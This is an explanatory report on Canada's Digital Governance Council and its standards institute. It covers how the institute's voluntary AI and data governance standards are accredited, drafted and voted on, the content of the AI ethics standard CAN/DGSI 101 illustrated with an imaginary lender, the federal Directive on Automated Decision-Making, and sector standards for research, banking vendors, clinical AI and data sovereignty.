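# The Digital Governance Council and its Canadian standards for AI and data governance

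## What is the Digital Governance Council, and how does it make a national standard?

The Digital Governance Council (the Council) is a Canadian not-for-profit organization that brings together senior executives from companies, governments and non-profits. Its standards division, the Digital Governance Standards Institute (the Institute), writes voluntary standards for how organizations handle digital technology, including artificial intelligence, data, cybersecurity, digital identity and vote-counting machines. The Council is not a regulator and cannot compel anyone to follow them. A federal accreditation system gives the standards their standing, and they take practical effect when buyers, companies and lawmakers decide to rely on them.

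### Voluntary standards and accreditation

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) is the federal Crown corporation, or state-owned company, that oversees the country's standards system. Its *Requirements & Guidance* (2019) defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The SCC accredits other organizations to write national standards and does not write them itself. The federal Auditor General's *Special Examination Report* (2019) counted ten accredited organizations.

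Standards are voluntary in that no government enforces them, but they can become mandatory in practice. According to the Digital Governance Standards Institute's website, this can happen when a regulation incorporates a standard, a buyer specifies it in a contract, or a customer demands a certificate. The Institute also counts commitments by Council members to adopt a standard, though these bind only the members who make them.

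Accreditation makes an organization responsible for developing, publishing and maintaining National Standards of Canada, which carry the prefix CAN/. To be accredited, an organization must have written procedures for reaching consensus, balanced committees, competent staff, facilities in Canada and a way to handle complaints. The SCC reassesses accredited organizations periodically and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. Under the 2019 rules, the SCC also approved each new National Standard unless the organization had earned the right to declare its own compliance, which required at least three years of assessments and five approved standards.

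These rules concern procedure. They also require every National Standard to carry a notice that users must judge for themselves whether the standard suits their purpose. A CAN/ prefix on an AI standard is therefore good evidence of how a committee wrote it, but it doesn't show that following the standard makes an AI system safer or fairer.

### National Standards and lighter documents

The Institute also publishes documents that are not National Standards. The Standards Council of Canada's *Flexible Standards-Based Strategies and Solutions* (2021) describes several types that are faster to produce, which unaccredited organizations may also write. The table lists the four types that appear in the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Work Program* (2026), with the SCC's estimates of how long each takes.

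| Type | Prefix | Who may write it | How people agree on it | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Standard of Canada | CAN/DGSI | Accredited bodies only | Balanced committee, public review and a vote | 18–24 months |
| Technical specification | DGSI/TS | Any experienced developer | Agreement among technical experts, with at least a limited peer review | 9–12 months |
| Publicly available specification | DGSI/PAS | Any experienced developer | A sponsor commissions it; a steering group and selected reviewers comment | 6–9 months |
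| Workshop agreement | DGSI/WA | Any experienced developer | Workshops, then comments on a draft | 2–6 months |

Workshop agreements have the least demanding process of these. The Standards Council of Canada's (SCC) *National Workshop Agreement* (2021) defines one as the product of a workshop that meets in place of the full committee process. A few of the Institute's documents, such as DGSI 119-1 on vote tabulators, have neither the CAN/ prefix nor any of the other labels. These appear to be what the SCC calls consensus standards. An accredited body publishes such standards without the national title, and the SCC expects them to acquire it in time.

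Citations can easily omit the part of the label that shows a document's type. In August 2024, the Digital Governance Standards Institute asked the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to recognize it as a standard setter. Its letter, *Request for Recognition as a Standard Setter* (2024), cited a document on AI vendors to banks as "DGSI 126" under the heading of issued standards. Only the list at the back gave the full designation, DGSI/WA 126, which identifies it as a workshop agreement. It is worth checking the prefix first when a contract or policy paper cites one of these documents.

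### From CIO Strategy Council to Digital Governance Council

The organization began in 2017 as the CIO Strategy Council, according to *Digital advocacy non-profits join forces to address barriers to scaling* (Mann, 2019). A CIO, or chief information officer, is the executive in charge of an organization's technology. Alex Benay, then the federal government's CIO, founded the council and co-chaired it with Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry, according to the Ottawa Business Journal's *Techopia Live*. Jenna Sudds, the council's first executive director, told the Journal that it had roughly 20 members from government and from industries such as banking, oil and gas, and food manufacturing. She hoped for about 40. Its plans already included writing Canadian technology standards.

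The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) accredited the young organization in April 2019, and the SCC's *Annual Report 2018-2019* (2019) presented the decision as a step towards national standards for the ethical use of data and AI. The first standard followed within six months. It covered automated decision systems, which make decisions or assist the people who make them. The Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019) reported that over 100 experts had taken part over a year, so the drafting must have started before accreditation. Benay had by then left government for MindBridge Ai, an AI company, but was still co-chair. He told the outlet that he would love to see Canadian organizations refuse to buy technology that did not follow the standard.

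The SCC, the federal body that accredits the organization, has also been its client. In December 2019 the SCC engaged it to write a cybersecurity standard for CyberSecure Canada, a certification program for small and medium-sized businesses, as reported in electricalindustry.ca's *New Standard in Development to Protect Canadian SMEs Against Cyberattacks* (2019).

The CIO Strategy Council renamed itself the Digital Governance Council on 30 January 2023. Its announcement listed four activities: running a forum for executives, testing new technologies with partners, writing standards through the newly created Institute, and certifying organizations (Digital Governance Council, 2023). Keith Jansa, the chief executive, later explained the change in the Council's *2023 Annual Report highlights*, saying that members had been discussing the AI regulations emerging abroad and wanted Canada to have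 more capacity of its own in conformity assessment, which means checking whether an organization meets a standard.

In the same year, the Council gained a route to international publication. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, which approved the Council as a submitter of "publicly available specifications". The term has a different meaning here than in the table above. The Council may submit its existing standards to the joint committee, whose members then decide whether to approve them for publication by ISO and IEC.

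Jansa was still chief executive on 6 October 2025, when he presented that year's results to members, according to the Digital Governance Council (2025). EPIC, a US privacy group, lists Balsillie as chair in an undated biography, *Jim Balsillie*. The Institute has its own executive director, a post Darryl Kingston held in August 2024.

### Members, money and committees

The Institute attached three documents to its 2024 letter, which were the Council's charter, the Institute's own rulebook (the Standards Setting Directives), and a chart of committees. Together they explain fairly fully who decides what.

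Organizations that operate in Canada can join the Council for $20,000 (Canadian) a year plus tax. Each sends an executive to the Executive Forum, which meets at least quarterly to compare experiences and identify problems that need collective action. A two-person Executive Committee sits above the forum. It consists of the chair of the Council and the chair of the Institute, one from business and one from the public sector. They appoint the chief executive and the Institute's executive director. When one of the chairs steps down, the chief executive appoints the successor in consultation with the presiding chair, which makes the arrangement somewhat circular. The charter describes no vote by members on any of these posts, though members may "signal" support for priorities.

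Two kinds of committee handle standards. The Standards Policy Committee sets priorities, approves or declines new projects, creates and dissolves technical committees, appoints their chairs and decides when to withdraw a standard. The chair of the Institute leads it, and it reports to the executive director. The technical committees draft the standards and vote on them. Anyone with an interest can join a technical committee for free, and the committees have no size limit.

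The directives list three sources of money: membership fees, sales of publications, and financial support from industry groups, governments or individuals with an interest in a particular standard. Sales presumably bring in little, since the Institute lets anyone download its standards free for non-commercial use. Support from interested parties is more sensitive because a trade association, for example, may help pay for a standard that its own members will have to meet. The safeguards against undue influence are the rules on balance and conflicts of interest, not limits on who may pay.

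### From proposal to publication

Any stakeholder may propose a standard. The Standards Policy Committee considers whether Canada needs it and whether another body is already doing the work. If it approves, the Institute posts a notice of intent on the SCC's public notification site, with the title, scope and reason for the project. The 2023 directives give the committee twelve months to reach a first working draft before the Institute must issue a new notice. In March 2025, the SCC's board approved accreditation rules that shorten the SCC's own deadline for getting past the proposal stage from twelve months to six (Conseil canadien des normes, *Exigences et lignes directrices du CCN*, 2025).

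The committee then writes the draft, mostly in online channels and video meetings, with Institute staff as its secretariat. SCC rules require the committee to build on a suitable international standard where one exists. Once the draft is ready, the public has at least 60 days to respond to a final call for comments. The Institute may shorten this to 45 days for urgent problems of safety, health or the environment. In a typical case from the Institute's 2026 work program, the public review of a proposed standard on AI in clinical decision support runs from 5 August to 5 October. A technical specification on moving financial data between providers had a 47-day review. A National Standard would have needed urgent grounds for a review that short.

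The committee may vote during the call for comments or afterwards. More than half of the committee's participants must vote in favour of a draft. At least two-thirds of the votes cast must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter may be negative.

Suppose a committee has 40 participants, of whom 21 vote for a draft, 6 vote against and 3 abstain. The 21 supporters make up 52.5% of the committee. If abstentions count as votes cast, 70% of the 30 votes are in favour and 20% are against, so the draft meets all three conditions. If the three abstainers vote against instead, both measures of support stay the same, but the negative votes rise to 9, or 30% of the votes cast, and the draft fails.

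A vote of 21 to 9 would have been enough at many other bodies. The SCC requires only a majority of members and two-thirds of votes cast, and the Canadian General Standards Board's *Frequently asked questions* lists the same two conditions. The Institute itself added the cap on negative votes, which makes its test stricter than the national minimum.

The one-quarter limit on negative votes is stricter if abstentions don't count as votes. With 22 votes in favour, 8 against and 2 abstentions, the negative votes are exactly a quarter of 32, and the draft passes. Without the abstentions, they are 26.7% of 30, and it fails. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) now excludes abstentions when it calculates the two-thirds in favour. If the Institute excludes them from both calculations, its two-thirds condition becomes redundant, because a vote with at most a quarter against must have at least three-quarters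 in favour. SCC rules also exclude negative votes that come without a reason. In the 21–9 case, if two of the nine opponents gave no reason, 7 of the remaining 28 votes would be negative, exactly a quarter, and the draft would pass.

Besides getting enough votes, the committee must have dealt with the comments it received, including those from the public. It must also respond to negative votes, either by changing the draft or by explaining to the voter why it refused. A reviewer who took no part in the drafting then checks that the committee followed SCC rules, and the Institute publishes the standard, normally in English and French.

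The Institute says on its website that it now measures this process in months rather than years. Its first standard took about a year, which fits that description, but the more recent CAN/DGSI 100-8, on where data resides and who has authority over it, does not fit. Public review of that standard closed on 31 January 2025, and the Institute recorded its publication on 8 July 2026, more than seventeen months later. This was apparently a revision, which might be expected to go faster, because the Institute had already listed the standard as published in August 2024.

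The Digital Governance Standards Institute says on its website that it reviews every standard annually, but its directives require only a review cycle of no more than five years from publication. The SCC's 2025 rules are looser, requiring a notice of review within five years and allowing up to three more years to finish the review. The Institute's July 2026 work program listed six documents as under maintenance, compared with 32 on its list of published documents two years earlier. One of the six was CAN/DGSI 101, its AI ethics standard, only a year after the second edition. These figures do not disprove the claim of annual reviews, since a quick review that changes nothing might not appear in a work program. An organization that relies on a standard should still plan on the five-year limit, because the directives do not require more frequent reviews.

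### How open is the process?

The technical committees are open, as claimed. Joining is free, every member has a vote, and outsiders can comment on drafts. More than 90 organizations agreed to be named as participants in the Institute's 2024 letter, including the federal privacy commissioner's office, the payments company Interac, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, and many municipalities and universities. But the list covers all the Institute's work, so it is weak evidence of the mix of members on any one committee.

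Under a rule on balance, each participant belongs to one of four categories (users, producers, government or regulators, and general interest), and no category may equal or outnumber the other three combined. On a committee of 40, producers could therefore hold at most 19 seats, two short of the 21 votes needed for approval. But if all 40 vote, 11 vendors could block a requirement they disliked by voting against it and giving reasons, because their votes would exceed a quarter of the total. SCC rules forbid using the vote to obstruct a standard, but it would be hard to tell obstruction from honest disagreement. Free entry can also stall a committee, because people who join and then lose interest still count as participants. If 20 of the 40 never vote, nothing can pass.

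Access to the Standards Policy Committee, where the Institute sets its agenda, is more restricted. Council members may sit on the committee as part of their membership, but everyone else must pay a fee that the executive director sets. The chair may also limit the committee's size. A consumer group can propose an AI standard and help draft it for free, but it has to pay for a say in whether the Institute takes the project on.

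Control over the technical committees was also concentrated. According to the chart of May 2024, the Institute's executive director chaired 18 of the 20 committees listed (one of them already disbanded), including Ethical AI, which was responsible for CAN/DGSI 101. That committee and 14 others had no vice-chair. A shortage of volunteers may explain this, and a chair on the Institute's staff at least has no product to sell. But a chair judges when a draft is ready for public review and when to call the vote, and this chair also ran the organization that needed finished standards to show for its work. The committee that appoints chairs also reports to the executive director.

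The directives address this concern in several ways. A chair must set aside any personal position, any stakeholder may nominate someone else for the post, and anyone with a conflict of interest must disclose it and withdraw from the discussion. A chair also cannot approve a standard without the committee's votes. However, the policy committee's secretariat picks the reviewer who checks the standard before publication, which makes that check less independent.

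Complaints about procedure go first to the Institute's staff, who have 60 days to respond. A dissatisfied complainant then has 30 days to appeal to the chair of the Standards Policy Committee, who can choose whether to convene a panel of outsiders. A panel's decision can be appealed within 90 days to the SCC, whose rulings on the accreditation criteria bind the Institute. The SCC appeal is the strongest safeguard because nobody at the Institute or the Council controls it, but it is open only to procedural complaints. Someone who thinks an AI standard requires too little of the organizations that use it can take that objection only to the technical committee that wrote the standard.

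## What does the AI ethics standard require, and how has it changed?

CAN/DGSI 101, the Council's AI ethics standard, sets minimum requirements for how an organization manages AI systems that make decisions or help people make them. It covers how managers assess the risks, what they check before a system goes into use, how they monitor its results, and where people can turn when a decision looks wrong. The official scope statements and published summaries give the standard's purpose, coverage and headings, but not its clauses.

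### From principles to a management process

IT World Canada reported that the Council set up two technical committees in its early days, one on data access and privacy and one on the ethical design and use of automated decision systems. The second committee planned to address unintended bias, "black boxes" (systems whose inner workings outsiders cannot see) and algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organization works out a system's likely effects. Jenna Sudds, then the executive director, said the project came from a perceived gap in Canadian participation and leadership in this kind of standard. Work on the standard ran from around the autumn of 2018 until its publication in October 2019.

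In May 2019, while that work was going on, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles for AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The standard borrows heavily from them, according to IT World Canada's *Canada's CIO Strategy Council publishes national AI standards*. Keith Jansa, by then the executive director, told the outlet that international principles didn't explain how to achieve openness or transparency. He presented the standard as a benchmark for the management process that organizations should have.

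Later research gives his diagnosis some support. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) collected 121 laws, guidelines, software tools and other means of putting AI principles into practice, and found that only 8 were standards. They concluded that a lack of effective tools was part of the gap between principles and their execution.

The standard covers only machine learning, meaning software that learns its rules from examples, and only when an organization uses it to automate decisions. Jansa said the Council wanted to avoid covering applications it had not described. The standard would therefore apply to a program that learned from past loans to reject certain applicants, but not to one that rejected the same people using a preset income cutoff.

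The Council claimed that no other "consensus-based" standard in the world had yet dealt with how to use automated decision systems responsibly. The Global Government Forum attributed this claim to the Council without endorsing it, so the Council is the only source given for it. The claim is also narrow, because it covers only consensus-based standards. Canada's federal government had already imposed duties on departments that automate decisions through a government policy, which doesn't contradict the Council's claim. That policy, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, took effect in April 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

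### The five parts, with a lender as illustration

The fullest published summary of the 2019 edition is *Can standards help a CIO address AI/ML risks?*, by the consultant Yogi Schulz in IT World Canada. He describes detailed questions for designers and operators under five headings: risk management framework, ethics by design, deployment, monitoring and maintenance, and appeals and escalation. He also calls the framework auditable, which implies that an organization needs written evidence for its answers, though it seems largely free to decide what those answers are.

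An imaginary lender can serve as an example. It has 120 employees, receives 1,000 loan applications a month, and has bought a machine-learning tool that scores each applicant's risk of default. The lender's choices and figures do not come from the standard.

Under the risk management framework, the lender has to work out what the tool could get wrong and who is responsible for it. The tool might reject people who would have repaid, approve people who can't, or turn down one group more often than another. The Global Government Forum reported that the standard fits AI into functions many companies already have, such as compliance, impact evaluation and planning. The lender decides how much risk to accept and how to divide the work. IT World Canada, writing about AI in finance, explained that financial institutions typically share responsibility for risk among the business, a risk management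 team and internal audit. A large bank can staff all three, but at a firm of 120 people, the head of lending may have picked the tool and a single risk officer may be the only person in a position to question the choice.

The heading "ethics by design" is an awkward fit for a company that buys a finished product, since the vendor made most of the design decisions. The lender can still choose among products and settings. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* suggests that buyers develop standardized criteria for evaluating AI systems. The lender might ask what data the vendor trained the tool on, whether the tool can give reasons for a score, and how its errors vary between groups. It could also run the tool on 2,000 of its old loans and compare the scores with what borrowers repaid. This test would not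 cover the applicants it refused, because the lender never learned whether they would have repaid.

Alex Benay, the co-chair, told the Global Government Forum in 2019 that buyers who used the standard were "guaranteeing" that they would not get technology that made decisions without its users' knowledge. A list of questions can't guarantee that, but it can make it more likely that someone will ask about it before signing the contract.

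At deployment, the lender decides how much authority to give the tool. MobileSyrup's *CIO Strategy Council releases standards for artificial intelligence use* listed transparency and safeguards that allow for human intervention among the standard's principles. Neither principle specifies how often a person should intervene. Suppose the lender lets the tool approve small loans alone but has a loan officer review every refusal. If the tool refuses 30% of 1,000 monthly applicants, the officer has 300 cases a month, or about 14 each working day. At ten minutes a case, the reviews take more than two hours a day. If a manager cuts this to one minute a case, the officer still formally reviews each refusal but will probably agree with the tool almost every time.

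Monitoring and maintenance begin once the tool is running. If the refusal rate rises from 30% to 42% over six months, the cause might be a weaker economy, a vendor's update or a fault. The lender must decide how often to check such figures and how large a change requires action. It must also decide whether to collect information on applicants' ethnicity or disability, which it may not already have. Without that information, it can't directly measure whether the tool treats applicants differently on those grounds, but collecting it creates a privacy risk.

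The last heading, appeals and escalation, concerns people who want to contest a result. Under the OECD principles, people should be able to understand and challenge what an AI system produces. For the lender, this could mean telling refused applicants the main reasons, sending appeals to an officer who had no part in the original decision, and letting that officer reverse it. Escalation covers problems larger than one case. If five appeals in a month involve the same mistaken income figure, the officer should be able to refer the problem to someone who can suspend the tool. The lender would again set the deadlines, staffing and trigger for suspension.

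### The 2025 edition

The AI Standards Hub's *Ethical design and use of automated decision systems* (2021), an entry in a British catalogue of AI standards, gives 1 October 2021 as the standard's publication date. That version was probably a revision within the first edition, because the Institute presented the next version as the second. The entry describes the requirements as "principles-based" and states that practices may depend on an organization's size, ownership, complexity and risk profile. The standard therefore made some allowance for smaller organizations before the Institute wrote an edition for them.

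Public review of that edition ran from July to 16 September 2024. The draft covered only the "use" of AI by small and medium organizations, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Have Your Say on the Ethical Use of AI* (2024). The published edition restored "design" to both the title and the scope, which fits better because the standard also covers tools an organization builds for itself. The Standards Council of Canada's *Ethical Design and Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small and Medium Organizations* (2024) gives the publication date as 31 December 2024, although the year in the standard's designation is 2025.

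The table compares that scope statement with the first edition's, which appears in *Ethical design and use of automated decision systems*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

| | First edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Protecting human values and incorporating ethics | Incorporating ethics |
| Intended users | All organizations | Small and medium organizations, typically with fewer than 500 employees |
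| Technology | Machine learning for automated decisions | The same, with generative AI expressly included |
| Origin of the tools | No mention | Internally developed tools, and third-party tools for internal use |
| Outside guidance named | OECD principles | OECD principles, the federal Directive and "NIST RMF" |

Some of the additions are clarifications. The Global Government Forum reported in 2019 that the standard covered the procurement of AI systems, so covering bought tools was not new. It is unclear whether "for internal use" includes a chatbot that a company buys for its customers. The loan tool is an easier case because the lender's own staff use it.

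The scope's reference to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, is harder to interpret because the standard is still limited to machine learning for automated decisions. A model that summarizes loan files for an officer would presumably be covered because it assists a decision, but one that drafts the lender's advertisements presumably would not. A small firm's most common uses of generative AI may therefore fall outside the standard.

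The standard offers help in aligning with both new references. "NIST RMF" presumably means the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary. The Directive is mandatory for federal departments, and following the standard does not by itself ensure compliance with it.

The statement of purpose no longer includes "protecting human values", though this may only be tidier drafting, since the OECD principles remain. The scope statement still specifies "minimum requirements" and "a framework and process", much as before, but it doesn't show whether the standard kept the five headings or made the requirements lighter.

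Larger organizations are no longer among the standard's intended users. According to a note, they "may also benefit" from it, and the scope does not bar them from using it. The Institute may have judged that they had other options. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, appeared in December 2023, and Mondaq's *Voluntary standards for responsible AI governance* explains that an independent party can certify organizations against it. A company with 5,000 employees that relied on the Canadian standard now has to decide whether a standard written for smaller organizations is enough.

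Another revision has begun. The Digital Governance Standards Institute placed the standard at stage 90.92 on 23 June 2026. The Institute's codes resemble those of the international system, in which 90.92 marks a decision to revise. The Institute's July work program gave no dates for a public review. The 2025 text remains current until a new edition appears.

### What a process standard leaves out

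None of the published descriptions includes a numerical limit on error or bias. Suppose the lender's tool approves 70% of applicants in one group and 56% in another. A cautious lender might tolerate a gap of only 5 percentage points and suspend the tool, while another might tolerate 20 points and keep using it. Both could have a risk framework, a monitoring schedule and a way to appeal, so both might conform to principles-based requirements. This makes the standard less useful as a test for buyers, which is how Benay hoped organizations would use it.

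A single national limit would be hard to write, however. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of every 100 in another. A tool that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 from the first group and 60 from the second. It would meet any cap on errors but breach any cap on the approval gap below 20 points. Choosing between the caps means deciding whether lenders should compensate for differences in people's circumstances, and a committee of volunteers has a weak mandate to settle that for the whole country. The right figure would also differ between a loan, a job application and a medical referral.

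Standards bodies can put technical detail in separate documents, as ISO does with its document on bias in AI systems, which sits alongside its AI management standard. *Standards for the control of algorithmic bias in the Canadian administrative context* (Heisler, 2022) proposes standards for preventing biased predictions, evaluating predictions and measuring disparities between groups. A national standard can also address both process and outcomes. Accessibility Standards Canada's 2025 standard on AI and people with disabilities uses a "process-and-outcomes framework", according to Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*.

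As a workable middle course, CAN/DGSI 101 could require each organization to choose a measure and a limit before deployment, record its reasons, and state what it will do if the system exceeds the limit. This would place little burden on the lender and would stop managers from deciding afterward that whatever gap they found was acceptable.

There is a stronger case for leaving out tests of general-purpose models, which many customers use for many tasks. Most organizations with fewer than 500 employees rent such models and can't inspect how the developer trained them, so a duty to test the whole model would fall on the wrong party. A lender, for example, can reasonably test a model on its own loan files and ask the developer for evidence about the rest.

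Size is also a rough guide to potential harm. The imaginary lender has only 120 employees but decides on 12,000 applications a year. The federal Directive instead ties an organization's duties to the effects of its decisions.

### How the federal Directive differs

The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. This includes rules-based systems, so a fixed cut-off for income would count. The Directive may also cover AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). It does not cover AI systems that play no role in administrative decisions, systems still in testing, or agents of Parliament such as the Auditor General and the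 privacy commissioner, according to a Government of Canada (2024) guide.

Before putting a system into production, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels, from little or no impact (level I) to very high and often irreversible impact (level IV). Requirements increase with the level. Level I requires no peer review, levels II and III require review by at least one qualified expert, and level IV by at least two, unless the department publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

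Suppose a federal department used the lender's tool for a public loan program. If the assessment put the tool at level II, it could refuse an applicant without direct human involvement. At level III, a person would have to make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, would have to approve the system. Level IV would require approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet. The private lender decides for itself how much to involve a person.

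The department would also have more power over the vendor. A department that uses proprietary software must keep the government's right to access and test the system for purposes such as audits and court proceedings, and to authorize outsiders to review it. A small lender could ask for the same terms but might not get them. The law firm Osler warned in *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that a competitor might end up reviewing a government vendor's product.

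The Directive is no stricter on numerical limits than the published accounts of the standard. Departments must test data and models for unintended bias before launch but have no common threshold to meet. Heisler's recommendations included ways to apply the proposed bias standards under the Directive. The Directive differs from the standard mainly in publicity and enforcement. Departments must publish their assessments and peer-review findings, and the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows.

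The government also invited 80 technical experts and chief information officers from the Council to a roundtable on the Directive's third review, according to IT World Canada's *CIOs and technical experts deliberate on government of Canada's directive*. Private companies have no equivalent binding AI rules. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) describes Canadian oversight as split between the public and private sectors, with efforts to pass binding private-sector legislation stalled. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. General privacy and human-rights laws still apply to the lender, but it can choose whether to follow CAN/DGSI 101 unless someone in a position to insist on it does so.

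## What do the sector AI standards and data governance standards add?

CAN/DGSI 101 sets out a general process for any small organization that automates decisions. The Digital Governance Standards Institute has also written AI documents for research institutions, for companies that sell AI to banks and, in draft, for health care. A separate series on data governance applies to organizations whether or not they use AI.

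### Research institutions

CAN/DGSI 128:2025 is a National Standard for universities, libraries, archives and laboratories that use AI. The Digital Governance Standards Institute explained in *Navigating AI and ML Implementation Within Research Institutions* that no existing standard dealt with bringing generative AI and machine learning into these institutions' internal systems. The Institute's Ethical AI committee led the work, and Matthew da Mota of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, chaired the drafting team.

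The standard sets minimum requirements for institutions that use AI to manage, preserve, analyze or distribute research data, according to Lexpert's *First-of-its-kind standard on AI and machine learning in research*. It covers record integrity, human oversight, user feedback, staff training, the environmental effects of the systems an institution chooses, and metadata, which is information that describes a record, such as its date and origin.

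Suppose an archive uses a model to write catalogue entries for 10,000 photographs, and the model gets the place or date wrong in 3% of them. Researchers may never find those 300 photographs. If the archive has kept the old entries and marked the new ones as written by a model, staff can trace and correct the mistakes. CAN/DGSI 101 would probably not help here, because the archive hasn't automated a decision. Many universities also have more than 500 employees, so they are outside that standard's intended users.

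Da Mota makes modest claims for the document. When the draft went out for a 60-day review ending on 19 May 2025, he described it as initial guidelines and the first of many steps, according to the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Public Review Open*.

### Vendors to financial institutions

DGSI/WA 126 sets baseline requirements for companies that sell AI and machine-learning products to financial institutions. It covers governance, data management, cybersecurity, monitoring, transparency and regulatory compliance over a product's whole life, according to the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *DGSI/WA 126 Remains Relevant to Financial Institutions and AI/ML Vendors*. A bank could ask a supplier about these subjects, such as how it will announce model updates or who will check whether accuracy has fallen.

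Banks seem to need help vetting outside vendors, the problem that WA 126 addresses. In May 2025, OSFI, the federal regulator of banks and insurers, asked participants at a workshop to name the main internal hurdles to managing AI-related security risks. Vetting outside vendors came second, at 56%, behind the speed of AI's advance, at 60%. The sample included only the people at that workshop.

The document is a workshop agreement, not a National Standard. The Institute has since reviewed it with unnamed experts and reaffirmed it unchanged. The Institute claims to conduct annual reviews, but the next one is due in three years, which is a long time to leave requirements for AI vendors unreviewed.

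### AI in clinical care

The draft CAN/DGSI 138 concerns clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals diagnose and treat patients. According to the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *New National Standard Proposed to Improve Transparency and Accountability for AI* (2026), its provisions include a summary that shows patients how AI contributed to a decision, human oversight, and the use of Canadian digital health standards for exchanging information. They also include "algorithmovigilance", or watching for harm from an algorithm in use, much as drug regulators watch for side effects.

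On a forum for patient advisers, Debra Turnbull replied to Johnston's *Comment on draft standard for Patient-Visible and Accountable AI* (2026) by pointing to the draft's requirement to trace training data. She also described an identifier, the UAII, that works like a licence plate for each AI module.

A tool might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at 30% and recommend antibiotics. With a useful summary, the patient would know that a tool was involved, what it recommended and whether the doctor agreed. If the hospital later found a fault in the tool, the identifier could help staff find other patients whose care it had influenced.

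The Ethical AI committee is responsible for the draft, with expertise from an outside partner, Zarori, and support from the Standards Council of Canada. Zarori's chief AI officer, Atif Malik, promised in the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *DGSI Set to Begin Work on New National Standard* that patients would become active partners through bias checks, appeals and plain summaries. The Institute's later list of key provisions includes the summaries but not the bias checks or appeals. The list may be incomplete, but patients who can see that AI influenced a decision still need to know how to challenge it.

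OntarioMD reported independent support for the aim in a market analysis by the Centre for Effective Practice, which found that clinical AI tools lacked transparency, standardization and accountability. Existing rules cover part of the problem. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), Health Canada's medical-device framework applies to software with a diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, but purely administrative tools need no device licence. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alberta's physician regulator, CPSA, advises physicians to tell patients an AI tool's purpose, how it contributes to their care, and any relevant risks or limitations. CAN/DGSI 138 could give hospitals and software developers a common way to supply that explanation.

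Public review closed on 5 October 2026. The committee then had to consider the comments and approve a final text, and no result was public as of November. Until the Institute publishes an edition, hospitals and vendors have only a draft whose requirements may change.

### Access, stewardship and sovereignty

The CAN/DGSI 100 series deals with data itself. Its parts range from security and remote access to health data and employee information, and the Data Governance committee is responsible for most of them.

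Part 2, published in May 2020, sets minimum requirements and privacy controls for giving third parties access to data. *New national standard for data governance published* (Lowey, 2020) reports that Part 2 covers organizational and risk management, control of access, and confidentiality. To follow it, a lender that sends loan files to an AI vendor would need to decide which of the vendor's staff can open the files and how to protect them.

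Keith Jansa told Lowey that standards like this would have helped resolve the privacy and security concerns about Sidewalk Labs' "smart city" project in Toronto, which the company had just cancelled. They could plausibly have helped with how a company handles data from street sensors, but whether a city should let a company collect that data at all is a political question that access controls can't settle.

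Part 7 describes how an organization should practise responsible data stewardship, the care of data that other people have an interest in. It covers leadership, legal compliance, accountability, the duties of data users and engagement with the public. The Institute intends it for conformity assessment. According to the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Revised National Standard Strengthens Guidance for Responsible Data Stewardship in Canada* (2026), the 2026 revision clarifies what organizations must disclose publicly and adds a reference on First Nations data sovereignty. It also changes the definition of a "data institution" to recognize that AI agents may sometimes do a steward's work.

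If a health-data trust lets an AI agent approve routine access requests, the new definition makes it harder for the trust to argue that those approvals fall outside the standard. The definition doesn't by itself settle who must answer for a wrong approval. The trust should name a person, because an agent can't answer to a regulator or compensate a patient.

The same committee has a new project that might be relevant to this problem. The Digital Governance Standards Institute lists it as CAN/DGSI 144, "Governance Verification Systems", with a subtitle that mentions "safety capsules" and "authority-bound execution". The second phrase may refer to checks that a system acts only within the permission someone has given it. Little beyond the title is public, and the Institute's website has listed the subject as exploratory work.

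Part 8 concerns digital sovereignty, or who ultimately controls an organization's data and technology. The second edition, published in July 2026, adds more guidance on AI and a framework for assessing digital sovereignty, according to Lexpert's *DGSI expands guidance for emerging technologies in revised national standard*. The Digital Governance Council's *SovereignReady Validation and Verification Program* lists the final draft's four domains as data, operations, technology, and organizational readiness and risk management.

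A hospital that keeps its records in a Toronto data centre might still lack full control over them. If a foreign company owns the centre, a court in that company's home country might order the company to hand over the records. The company's administrators might also work abroad, and the hospital might be unable to move to another supplier.

The new edition also distinguishes national from organizational sovereignty, and the two can conflict. If the hospital moved everything to a Canadian supplier that was very hard to leave, the data would be more firmly under Canadian control, but the hospital itself would still have little control.

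### Data collaboration without copies

Part 9 requires more of an organization's programmers than the other three parts do, because it concerns how they build new software. It first appeared in 2023 as "Zero-Copy Integration" and is now titled "Data Collaboration Framework".

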